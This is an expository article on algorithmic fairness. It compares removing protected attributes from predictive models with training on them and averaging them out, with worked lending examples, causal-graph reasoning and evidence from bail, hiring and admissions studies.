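# Removing protected attributes from predictive models versus adjusting for them as confounders

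## Protected attributes, group fairness criteria and causal graphs

Banks, insurers, courts and hospitals use predictive models to estimate things they do not yet know about a person. A lender, for instance, may use a model fitted to past loans to estimate an applicant's chance of default from income, address and payment history. Past loans often show differences between races, sexes and other groups that discrimination law protects, and the model will tend to reproduce those differences unless the modeller addresses them. One broad remedy is to remove the protected characteristic, or every trace of it, from the model. The other is to include the characteristic during training and adjust for it, much as an epidemiologist adjusts for age when comparing the death rates of two towns.

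Removing a protected attribute is meant to produce predictions that do not depend on it, while adjusting for it is meant to keep the model's other inputs from absorbing its effect. Suppose that default is more common in one racial group, for whatever reason, and that members of this group mostly live in a few postcodes. A model that excludes race may then give a lower score to everyone in those postcodes. This error is called omitted-variable bias. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) explains that it arises when an analysis leaves out a factor that affects the outcome and correlates with an included variable, which then picks up part of the missing factor's effect.

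### Attributes, proxies and labels

A protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as race or sex that law or ethics restricts as a basis for decisions. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MS&E 125 course, lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability for the United States, though the exact list depends on the statute. The features, X, are the model's other inputs. The outcome, Y, is what the model predicts, where Y = 1 if a person defaults and Y = 0 if they repay. The model outputs a score, R, which is its estimate of the probability that Y = 1. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1.

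A proxy is a feature that carries information about A and lets a model act on A indirectly. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) formally defines it as a feature that correlates with the protected class and causally influences the system's output. Under this definition, a postcode that correlates with A is not a proxy if the model ignores it.

Features that individually reveal little about A can reveal a lot about it in combination. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured this by training a second classifier to predict A from X and recording how often it ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The classifier scored 0.998 when predicting sex from chest X-rays and 0.93 when predicting sex from the features of Adult, a standard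 income dataset, but only about 0.69 when predicting race from the records of American criminal defendants. Depending on the dataset, the features that remain after dropping A can therefore contain nearly all of the information about it or rather little.

Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome Y differs from the true outcome in a way that depends on the group. The usual example is from criminal justice, where courts want to know who will reoffend, but the records show who was rearrested, which also depends on where the police patrol. Random errors are less of a concern. When errors are not random, according to *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), a model may predict the recorded outcome well and still be inaccurate about the true one.

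Including A as an input does not fix this. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts diabetes from age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index, and was trained on whether a doctor had diagnosed the disease. Its scores were too low for every group when compared with a measure that also used blood tests, and the shortfall was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

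Proxies and label bias make each other worse. Ceccon and colleagues took existing datasets, relabelled some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes as bad in the training data, and then compared how often the model recognised a truly good outcome in each group. On Adult, relabelling 20% of women's high incomes widened the gap between the sexes from 8 to 21 percentage points. On the defendants' records, where proxies for race are weak, even relabelling every good outcome made no significant difference to the gap. This is probably because strong proxies let a model identify the disadvantaged group and learn the false labels for that group alone, whereas with weak proxies the false labels affect predictions for everyone. The comparison rests on only eight pairings of a dataset with an attribute, though removing proxies one at a time in two datasets also reduced the effect of the false labels.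 The test data were random samples of the original datasets, so any label bias in the originals remained in the labels used to measure the gap.

### A lender with two groups

A small invented population is enough to make the later arguments exact. A lender wants to predict default. Its applicants fall into two groups of equal size, A = 1 and A = 0, and the lender knows one feature, whether an applicant lives in a certain district (X = 1) or elsewhere (X = 0). In group 1, 80% live in the district; in group 0, 20% do. The recorded default rate is

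P(Y = 1 | X, A) = 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.3A.

| Applicants | Share of all applicants | Recorded default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, in the district | 40% | 0.6 |
| Group 1, elsewhere | 10% | 0.4 |
| Group 0, in the district | 10% | 0.3 |
| Group 0, elsewhere | 40% | 0.1 |

The base rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 in group 1 and 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14 in group 0. The gap is 42 percentage points, of which 12 arise because more of group 1 live in the district, where default is more common in both groups. The other 30 come from the term 0.3A.

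That term has at least two possible explanations. Members of group 1 may really default more often than their neighbours in group 0, perhaps because they have less family wealth, which the lender does not observe. Or the term may be label bias. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 + 0.2X for everybody, but the lender's collections staff write off late payers from group 1 as defaulters when they would have waited for the same payers from group 0. The true base rates would then be 0.26 and 0.14, but the records would contain the same table. The lender cannot tell from its data which explanation is right, and more loans of the same kind would not help, because they would only reproduce the table more precisely.

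Judging whether recorded outcomes are biased requires outside knowledge, and even a slight bias can matter. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how the fairness assessment of a criminal risk score changes with the assumed error in arrest records. On two real datasets, small biases in the recorded outcome were enough to put the original conclusions in doubt.

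### Three group criteria and why they conflict

Researchers have proposed dozens of tests for whether a score treats groups fairly. Three of them matter here. Demographic parity, also called independence, requires the scores to have the same distribution in every group:

P(R | A = 0) = P(R | A = 1).

If the lender refuses everybody above some cut-off, demographic parity implies equal refusal rates. Equalized odds, also called separation, imposes the same equality among people with the same outcome:

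P(R | Y = y, A = 0) = P(R | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1.

With a cut-off, this means that the lender refuses the same share of future defaulters in both groups, and also the same share of people who would have repaid. Calibration by group concerns what a score means. Among people with a score of p, a share p should have the outcome, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | R = p, A = a) = p, for every p and a.

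*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds out of dissatisfaction with demographic parity. It points out that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. A lender that predicted every outcome correctly could also violate demographic parity. With perfect predictions, the lender above would refuse 56% of group 1 and 14% of group 0. Equalized odds permits perfect predictions, but both it and calibration treat the recorded Y as the truth. If the 0.3 is label bias, a score can pass either test and still treat group 1 unfairly. Demographic parity does not use Y, which is a reason to prefer it where nobody trusts the records.

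The disagreement became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Journalists at ProPublica argued that it was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same thing for both races. The figures in Stanford MS&E 125's chapter, for 5,278 defendants, support both claims. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 42% of Black and 22% of white defendants as medium or high risk, which clearly violates equalized odds. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 65% of Black and 60% of white defendants were rearrested, which is close to equal. The overall rearrest rates were 52.3% for Black defendants and 39.1% for white defendants.

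A better score would not have settled the argument, because when base rates differ between groups, no score can in general satisfy even two of the three criteria. To see why, let b be a group's base rate, u the average score of its members who default, and v the average score of those who repay. The group's average score is then bu + (1 − b)v.

- Calibration makes the average score equal to b. The lender's two groups would have to average 0.56 and 0.14, so demographic parity fails.
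- Calibration also gives bu + (1 − b)v = b, which rearranges to v/(1 − u) = b/(1 − b). The right-hand side is 1.27 for group 1 and 0.16 for group 0. Equalized odds would require the same u and v in both groups, and no single pair produces both numbers. The only escape is u = 1 and v = 0, a perfect forecast.
- Demographic parity and equalized odds together require bu + (1 − b)v to come out the same for two different values of b. That happens only if u = v, in which case defaulters and repayers have the same average score and the score is of little use.

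Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved the second of these results in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They also showed that a score can come close to meeting the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. These limits apply whether a computer or a judge assigns the scores.

None of the three most popular group criteria is equivalent to the absence of proxy discrimination. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) constructs a pricing model that is free of proxy discrimination and finds that its natural price fails all three, a result its authors call puzzling. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) warns that a test for proxy discrimination and a test for demographic parity among comparable customers can give opposite results on the same data. A firm therefore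 has to decide which criterion it wants to meet before it can say whether its model passes.

### Reading a causal graph

The group criteria describe a pattern in the data but not how it arose. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, stress that statistical measures alone cannot separate the mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data. Reasoning about mechanisms requires writing down assumptions, usually as a causal graph.

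A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. If there is no arrow from one variable to another, the first is assumed to have no direct effect on the second. The arrows cannot form a loop. The graph represents a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that determine each variable from its direct causes and from background factors outside the graph. A path is any route along the arrows, regardless of which way they point. Whether a path carries a statistical association between its two ends depends on the variables in the middle, which come in three kinds.

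A confounder influences two other variables, as in the graph X ← C → Y. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and crime, so the two rise and fall together even though neither causes the other. Comparing only days of equal temperature holds the confounder fixed and removes the association.

A mediator is a variable through which one variable influences another (X → M → Y). In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women, a gap that arose partly because women and men applied to different departments. In Plečko and Bareinboim's graph, gender influences admission both directly and through choice of department. Comparing applicants within a department blocks the indirect path and leaves the direct one. The graph does not determine whether the indirect path counts as discrimination.

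A collider is a common effect of two variables, such as K in X → K ← Y. The path carries no association unless the collider is held fixed. If either of two unrelated diseases is enough to put a person in hospital, hospital patients without the first disease are more likely to have the second. A lender that trains its model only on the loans it approved risks creating similar associations, because approval depends on several applicant characteristics.

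With this vocabulary it is possible to say what adjustment does. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, write do(X = x) for an action that sets X to x for everybody, as opposed to picking out the people who happen to have X = x. In the graph, the action deletes every arrow into X, since X no longer responds to its usual causes. Take the graph in which A influences both X and Y, and X influences Y. After the deletion, A and X are independent. The action does not alter the sizes of the groups, P(a), or the way Y responds to X and A, P(Y | x, a). The outcome under the action is therefore

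P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₐ P(Y | x, a) P(a).

This is the adjustment formula. It finds the outcome rate at x separately in each group and then averages over the groups in proportion to their size in the whole population. Ordinary observation uses other weights:

P(Y | x) = Σₐ P(Y | x, a) P(a | x).

The two formulas differ only in their last factor. In the lender's population, 80% of the district's residents belong to group 1, but only half of all applicants do, so when X = 1 the two formulas give group 1 weights of 0.8 and 0.5. The adjustment formula also requires people from both groups at each value of X, because otherwise P(Y | x, a) is undefined for the missing group.

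The weights used to average results across groups can reverse a conclusion. In an example Pearl and colleagues work through, 350 of 700 patients take a drug. Recovery rates are higher with the drug than without it among both men (93% versus 87%) and women (73% versus 69%). But 263 of the 350 patients who take the drug are women, who recover less often than men with or without it, so the raw recovery rates are about 78% with the drug and 83% without. Weighting the rates for each sex by the 357 men and 343 women in the full sample gives 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without.

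Adjusting for extra variables can bias an estimate. If a drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, adjusting for blood pressure after treatment hides part of the benefit. Under the back-door criterion, a set of variables is fit for adjustment if it blocks every back-door path from X to Y and contains nothing that X influences. A back-door path begins with an arrow into X, such as X ← A → Y, and carries association that X did not cause. The set need not include every common cause. If social class affects both a patient's weight and the decision to take the drug, but affects recovery only through weight, adjusting for weight is enough even if nobody recorded class.

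All this concerns the effect of an action, such as moving somebody into or out of the district, and a lender that forecasts default is not taking that action. Machine-learning papers often use "confounder" more loosely, for any variable that correlates with both the inputs and the target. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) objects to a paper that called gender a confounder in predicting people's age from biological measurements, since gender does not affect a person's age. It recommends caution with the term unless modellers have first defined the causal quantity they want to estimate.

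## Leaving the attribute out of the model

Unawareness means training and using a model without the protected attribute as an input. American lenders commonly do this. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) notes that underwriting algorithms exclude race and gender to comply with fair lending law but can still favour some groups. The usual explanation is that other features act as proxies for the attribute, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) judges unawareness generally insufficient for fairness for this reason. A stricter variant, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls suppression, also drops features that correlate strongly with the attribute. Suppression removes obvious proxies such as postcode, but it can miss combinations of features that each correlate only weakly with the attribute, and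 the model loses whatever else the dropped features predicted.

If a blind model is linear, we can use a little algebra to work out how far its predictions will be off and in whose favour, which we can't tell just from knowing that proxies exist.

### What a blind model learns

Suppose that the outcome follows

Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂A + e,

where e is random error unrelated to X and A. A modeller who leaves out A and fits Y to X alone by least squares obtains the weight Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Substituting the equation for Y turns the numerator into b₁Var(X) + b₂Cov(X, A), since e does not vary with X. Dividing by Var(X) gives

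learned weight on X = b₁ + b₂ Cov(X, A)/Var(X).

The second term is the omitted-variable bias. It equals the effect of A on the outcome, with X held fixed, times the slope from a regression of A on X. Collecting more data does not shrink it.

In the lender's population, Cov(X, A) = 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 and Var(X) = 0.25, so the slope is 0.6. The blind model's weight on the district is therefore 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38, nearly twice the 0.20 in a model that includes race.

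The same thing happens in nonlinear models. A blind model that fits its data well predicts P(Y = 1 | x), the observed rate among people with features x. This equals the full model's prediction, P(Y = 1 | x, a), averaged over the groups with weights P(a | x). The blind model therefore implicitly uses X as a proxy for A, even if nobody intended it. In the district, where 80% of residents belong to group 1, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. Elsewhere it is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16.

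| Applicants | Full model | Blind model |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, in the district | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Group 1, elsewhere | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Group 0, in the district | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Group 0, elsewhere | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The predictions change most for people who live where few members of their group live. They rise by 24 percentage points for members of group 0 in the district and fall by 24 for members of group 1 outside it. The average score falls from 0.56 to 0.464 in group 1 and rises from 0.14 to 0.236 in group 0, so the gap between the groups narrows from 42 points to about 23.

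Blindness does not always narrow the gap. Let d be the difference between the two groups' average values of X, and ρ the correlation between X and A. The gap between the groups' average predictions is then

full model: b₁d + b₂
blind model: b₁d + ρ²b₂.

For the lender, d = 0.6 and ρ² = 0.36, so the gap is 0.12 + 0.3 = 0.42 with A in the model and 0.12 + 0.108 = 0.228 without it. Dropping A leaves the part of the gap that comes from X unchanged and shrinks A's own part to a fraction ρ² of its size. If both parts disadvantage the same group, as they do here, the gap narrows. If A's part instead compensates a group for a disadvantage in X, dropping A removes most of the compensation and the gap can widen.

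With several features, ρ² becomes the share of the variation in A that they jointly explain. When the features predict A almost perfectly, as chest X-rays do with sex, this share is close to 1 and the blind model is nearly the same as the full one.

### What counts as proxy discrimination

The blind lender can be described as using the district as a proxy for race, but people mean different things by this. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) separates the idea into relationships between the proxy, the attribute and the prediction. The main ones all hold in the lender's blind model.

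| Relationship | Meaning | In the lender's blind model |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The proxy can recreate the attribute | Guessing the group from the district is right 80% of the time |
| Proxy use | The proxy influences the prediction | The district has a weight of 0.38 |
| Target unused | The attribute itself does not influence the prediction | Race is not an input |
| Bottom-line impact | Predictions differ with the attribute | The groups average 0.46 and 0.24 |
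| Substitution | The model uses the proxy because the attribute is unavailable | Dropping race raises the weight from 0.20 to 0.38 |

Published definitions combine these in different ways. If capacity and use are enough, the district is a proxy even in the full model, where its weight of 0.20 reflects only differences between people of the same group. A regulator who adopted this definition would have to object to any use of the district. Prince and Schwarcz, whose definition Tschantz also discusses, require that the model use the feature because of its correlation with the attribute. Only the additional 0.18 meets that requirement. A regulator could then let the lender keep the district if it reduced the weight to 0.20, but the lender would need data on race to find that number.

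A feature's capacity to act as a proxy also depends on which population the auditor examines. Tschantz imagines a feature that correlates with race in the United States as a whole and in Atlanta, but not in the state of Georgia. He does not settle on a single definition and treats the term as covering a cluster of related concerns.

### Hiring, admissions and bail

Leaving gender out of a hiring model widened the gap between men and women selected in a simulation from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. For *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan generated artificial records of job applicants with two features, experience and gender. The outcome was whether the company hired the applicant after an interview, and about 20% were hired. Men made up about 66% of the applicants and had more experience on average. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to four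 fifths of the records and tested it on the rest. With gender as an input, the model was 77% accurate and women made up 27% of the people it selected. Without gender, accuracy fell to 74% and the share of women to 17%.

The result occurred because the first model's weight for gender offset women's shorter records. The weight was negative for men, since women in these data were more likely to get the job than men with the same experience. Without it, the model could not distinguish a suitable woman with little experience from a less suitable man with the same amount. Reid and O'Callaghan created the data themselves, so the simulation shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is. They acknowledge this and add that dropping an attribute can also make outcomes more equal.

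The compensating pattern is plausible wherever a feature understates one group's ability. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of college applications that include letters from high school teachers. If some teachers write weaker letters for Black students than for equally able white students, Black students will earn better college grades than their letters suggest. Only an algorithm with access to race can detect this and raise its predictions for Black applicants. This correction works only if the college grades are accurate. If lecturers marked Black students down to the same extent, the grades would match the letters and the algorithm would make no correction.

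*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that a preference for fairness should change how a college uses its predictions, not how it makes them. In its empirical example from college admissions, including race in the model could increase both equity and efficiency. However many students a college wants to admit from a given group, it will get the strongest ones by ranking that group's applicants with the best available prediction, and withholding race can only make that ranking worse. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) derives the corresponding rule, which is to rank applicants on all the available information and then set a separate admission threshold for each group.

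This argument depends on separate thresholds, which the law may not allow. With one threshold for everybody, including race helps a group only if race receives a positive weight for that group. More recently, Sanchez (2025), in *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, compared models that predict first-year college grades and concluded that excluding race and ethnicity introduced no notable bias and might even improve fairness. Sanchez works for ACT, which sells the admissions test used in the models Sanchez favours, so the company has an interest in the result. Sanchez's finding is still compatible with that of the 2018 paper, because Sanchez assessed predictions and the 2018 paper was about admission decisions that use group-specific thresholds.

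Some evidence from lending counts against leaving the attribute out. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* used a large public dataset from a global fintech lender to simulate how different anti-discrimination laws would affect gender discrimination. Ovchinnikov (2022), who co-wrote that paper, concludes in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* that collecting protected attributes may reduce discrimination and increase profits.

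Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, analysed 595,186 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or be rearrested if released before trial. The model used the current charge and the criminal record, but not race, ethnicity or gender. They then tested whether it would recommend release equally often for white and Black defendants who would in fact behave the same way if released.

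That is hard to measure because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. New York assigns judges to shifts by rotation, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random, and some of the 268 judges released many more people than others. Plotting the misconduct rate among the defendants they released against each judge's release rate, then extending the curve to a release rate of 100%, gives an estimate for all defendants. By this method, 34.6% of white and 43.6% of Black defendants would have engaged in misconduct if released.

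With the cut-off set to release 73% of defendants, as the judges did, the algorithm recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was still 7.9 points. A simpler regression model gave similar results, with a gap of 9.1 points overall and 6.7 points among those with the same potential for misconduct. Most of the disparity was among defendants who would have engaged in misconduct. The estimates imply that the algorithm would have released about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would not have engaged in misconduct, the difference was statistically significant only when the algorithm released few defendants overall.

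This is good evidence that leaving out race does not produce equal treatment in the sense of equalized odds. It doesn't show that leaving out race widened the gap in error rates, because the study had no model trained with race for comparison. With base rates this far apart, we would expect some gap from any calibrated score. The outcome may also contain label bias, since misconduct includes rearrest.

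*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), a follow-up by the same authors, traces the gap to particular inputs in a linear risk score. The score has 12 inputs, none of them race. Each input's contribution to the gap is its weight multiplied by the difference in that input between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants who posed the same risk. All 12 inputs differed in this way, and nearly all of them raised Black defendants' scores, by 2.5 percentage points in total. Using race to adjust the inputs removed this gap. The adjusted model's squared error was also 12.1% lower than the original's, but this gain came from correcting for the missing outcomes of detained defendants, which alone lowered the error by about 12.5%. The adjustment for race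 therefore made the model slightly less accurate.

### The case for blindness

A blind model gives the same score to any two applicants who match on every feature except the protected attribute. The lender's full model rates a member of group 1 in the district at 0.60 and a next-door neighbour from group 0 at 0.30, and many people would regard that as discrimination however well the records support it. An auditor can also confirm that a model is blind by reading its list of inputs, and the lender need not collect anyone's race.

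Some evidence suggests that the public cares about this. *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (2017) reports four surveys about an algorithm that recommends courses to students. In all four, women objected more strongly than men to using gender if that made the algorithm less likely to recommend science classes to women, even if it also made the algorithm more accurate. The question was about a use of gender that harms women, so the answers are weak evidence of what people think of a use that helps them.

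Label bias is a stronger argument for leaving the attribute out. If the lender's 0.3 is entirely an artefact of its records, the true default rates are 0.30 in the district and 0.10 elsewhere, in both groups. The full model overestimates the risk of every member of group 1 by 30 percentage points and is accurate for group 0. The blind model overestimates everyone's risk, by 24 points in the district and 6 elsewhere, which averages 20.4 points for group 1 and 9.6 for group 0. The blind model fits the records less well, but its mean squared error against the true risks is 0.031, compared with 0.045 for the full model. It is still unfair to group 1, because the district carries part of the false signal, and stronger proxies would carry more.

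*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* proposes, as a general rule, that modellers exclude a feature if, with the other features held fixed, its correlation with the recorded outcome has the opposite sign from its correlation with the true one. The paper's example is geography in models that predict arrest. Where people live may be only weakly related to whether they commit crimes, but it affects how easily they acquire a criminal record, so excluding geography may bring the model closer to actual behaviour. The rule is hard to apply because modellers do not observe the true outcome.

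Even with sound labels, leaving the attribute out may reduce accuracy very little. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, start from the observation that many models can be about equally accurate on the same data but classify some people differently. This is called model multiplicity, and it arises mainly near the cut-off. For people with a 52% chance of the outcome, predicting "no" is right 48% of the time, compared with 52% for "yes". Changing the classification of many such people barely affects accuracy, but it can greatly change how many members of each group are above the cut-off.

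Logistic regression tends to exaggerate group differences for predictions near 0.50. It adds a fixed amount for group membership to the log-odds, so a shift that moves a prediction from 0.90 to 0.95 also moves one from 0.50 to 0.68. Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with New York census data, using education and sex to predict whether people earn at least $50,000. Their model classified men as high earners if they had about an associate's degree or more, but women only if they had about a master's degree. It classified 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women as high earners. Dropping sex lowered accuracy only from 70.0% to 69.9%, but changed these shares to 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women. The gap shrank and reversed because the women in the data had more education.

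They then compared models with and without the attribute on two large US census datasets and a Swiss dataset of 69,372 job seekers, using both logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees. The attributes were sex and race in the American data, and gender and citizenship in the Swiss data. Dropping the attribute never reduced accuracy by more than 1%, and it reduced the difference between the groups' rates of positive classification by 15% to 80%, with a reduction of around 20% for race. The American datasets contain between 1.4 and 3.2 million records each, so small samples are unlikely to explain the results.

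The paper also examines a controversial algorithm designed for Austria's public employment service. The algorithm sorted job seekers by their chances of finding work and reserved costly training for those in the middle. It lowered women's scores for their gender and lowered them further for caring duties, which did not affect men's scores. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the group with the poorest chances, which would receive no training. Defenders said the model reflected real chances in the labour market. Höltgen and Oliver did not have the Austrian data, so they built an approximation from the Swiss records. Using decision trees, the approximation classed 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men as too high-risk for training when gender was an input, and 6.1% of women and 4.5% of men when it was not. Removing gender hardly changed how well the model ranked job seekers by risk.

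These results are consistent with the hiring simulation. The effect of dropping the attribute reverses because sex counted against women in the New York data, while gender counted in their favour in the simulation. The more serious limitation is that Höltgen and Oliver assess fairness by demographic parity, which does not depend on the actual outcome. If a lender used the New York model to judge who could afford a loan, the blind version's higher rate for women would look like an error, since fewer women than men in the census data earn that much. Höltgen and Oliver do not claim that unawareness is enough for fairness, and they recommend trying both kinds of model and giving a reason for using the attribute.

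Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, recommend the opposite, training on all the variables and assessing fairness afterwards. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not test it on data. They reason that a model without the sensitive variables must be less fair than the full model, equally fair or fairer. Because the full model is preferable or equivalent in two of these three cases, they conclude that it is usually the better choice. This does not follow, because they give no reason to think the three cases are equally likely. In most of Höltgen and Oliver's experiments, the model without the sensitive variables was fairer by the measure they used.

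For the third case, Danesi and colleagues propose keeping the full model but replacing its predictions with the blind model's for the people it treats unfairly. If there are few such people, overall accuracy suffers little. However, somebody has to decide who they are, and if group membership determines which model scores a person, the procedure loses the equal treatment that made the blind model attractive.

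### When dropping the attribute makes no difference

The omitted-variable bias is a product, b₂ × Cov(X, A)/Var(X), so it disappears if either factor is zero. Suppose first that X is unrelated to A. If each group made up half of the residents both in the district and elsewhere, the blind model would predict 0.45 and 0.25, and the district would keep its weight of 0.20. The model would be less accurate than the full one because it could not distinguish the groups, but it would not shift the effect of race onto the district. Its scores would also satisfy demographic parity. With many features the condition is hard to meet, because no combination of them may predict A. A modeller can check this by training a second classifier, as Ceccon and colleagues did.

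The bias also disappears if A is uninformative given X, meaning that people with the same features have the same recorded outcome rate in every group. The full model and the blind model then make identical predictions. Danesi and colleagues suggest testing for this by taking one person, generating 100,000 records that differ only in the sensitive attribute, and dropping the attribute if the predictions hardly change. For an attribute with two values, comparing two records for each of many people would be more useful, because the effect may vary from person to person.

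A model can also pass this test when its other features reveal race almost perfectly. It may then give race itself little weight because these proxies supply nearly the same information. Dropping race would hardly change the predictions, and race would still affect them through the proxies.

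## Training with the attribute and averaging it out

A lender that leaves race out of its model gives the district a weight of 0.38, although living there raises the default rate by only 0.20 within each group. To recover the 0.20, the lender can train the model with race as an input, then calculate each applicant's prediction once for each group and average the results using the same weights for everyone. The resulting attribute-averaged prediction does not use the applicant's own race.

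### How the averaging works

The procedure has three steps.

1. Fit a model of the outcome on the features and the attribute. This gives an estimate, μ(x, a), of P(Y = 1 | x, a).
2. Choose a reference distribution for the attribute, P*(a), which is a set of weights that add up to 1. The usual choice is each group's share of the population.
3. For a person with features x, calculate μ(x, a) for every group, including those the person does not belong to, and take the weighted average:

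h(x) = Σₐ μ(x, a) P*(a).

The last step does not use the person's own group, so the lender needs data on race to train the model but not to score a new applicant.

Each group makes up half of the lender's applicants, so the prediction is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 for anyone in the district and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 for anyone elsewhere. The district's weight is the difference between these predictions, which is back to 0.20.

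| Applicants | Full model | Blind model | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, in the district | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Group 1, elsewhere | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Group 0, in the district | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Group 0, elsewhere | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The blind model implicitly weights by P(a | x), which depends on where the applicant lives. Weighting by P(a) instead prevents the district from serving as a proxy for the applicant's race.

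With P(a) as the reference distribution, h(x) is the adjustment formula for P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)). It is a causal estimate only when that formula's conditions hold. The lender could interpret 0.45 as the default rate that would result from moving everybody into the district only if race blocks every back-door path between district and default. If family wealth affects both where people live and whether they repay, and race does not fully account for it, part of the 0.20 is due to wealth. The features must also come before the outcome. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, warn that a feature influenced by both the outcome and the attribute is a collider, and including it can make the attribute appear to affect the outcome when it does not.

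A lender that only wants to remove the proxy effect can use the formula without interpreting the weights as causal, because the omitted-variable bias follows from algebra either way.

The average score is now 0.41 in group 1 and 0.29 in group 0. The remaining gap of 0.12, b₁d, comes from the district. Averaging completely removes the attribute's own contribution, b₂, whereas dropping the attribute leaves ρ²b₂. Averaging does not always help the disadvantaged group. In the Gradient Institute's hiring simulation, the weight on gender offset women's shorter records, and averaging would remove that offset entirely.

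### From worker profiling to bail

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed the method for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a service. Such models often use contentious inputs, such as postcodes and credit scores, which correlate with a prohibited characteristic. The method removes the proxy effects while keeping accuracy that would be lost by banning these inputs. Pope and Sydnor illustrated it with data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, an American system that identifies unemployed people likely to exhaust their benefits and refers them to help finding work.

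Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, applied the method to bail. Pope and Sydnor had classified inputs as socially acceptable, unacceptable or contentious. Yang and Dobbie consider such classifications too open to dispute and treat all inputs that correlate with race alike.

They explain the method with an invented population of 50 Black and 50 white defendants, in which 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record. The model predicts who will miss a court date. In a linear regression that includes race, having a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk and being Black adds 33.0. Without race, having a record adds 70.7 points. Their "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm keeps the 54.1 points for a record and replaces each defendant's race with the population average of 0.5. The average predicted risk is 60 points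 higher for Black defendants than for white defendants when the model includes race, 35 points higher when it leaves race out, and 27 points higher when race is averaged.

Entering the average race gives the same result as averaging the predictions in a linear model, but not in a logistic regression. If a logistic regression predicts 0.90 for a defendant as a member of one group and 0.50 as a member of the other, averaging the predictions with equal weights gives 0.70, but entering a race of 0.5 gives 0.75.

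Yang and Dobbie then used 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 of Black and white men whom judges had released before trial. The inputs were age, current charges, criminal record, earlier failures to appear and the average income of the county of arrest. Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss a court date than white defendants with the same inputs. The researchers simulated releasing the half of the sample with the lowest predicted risk.

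| Model | Black share of released defendants | Released defendants who missed a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race left out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Race averaged out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Trained on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

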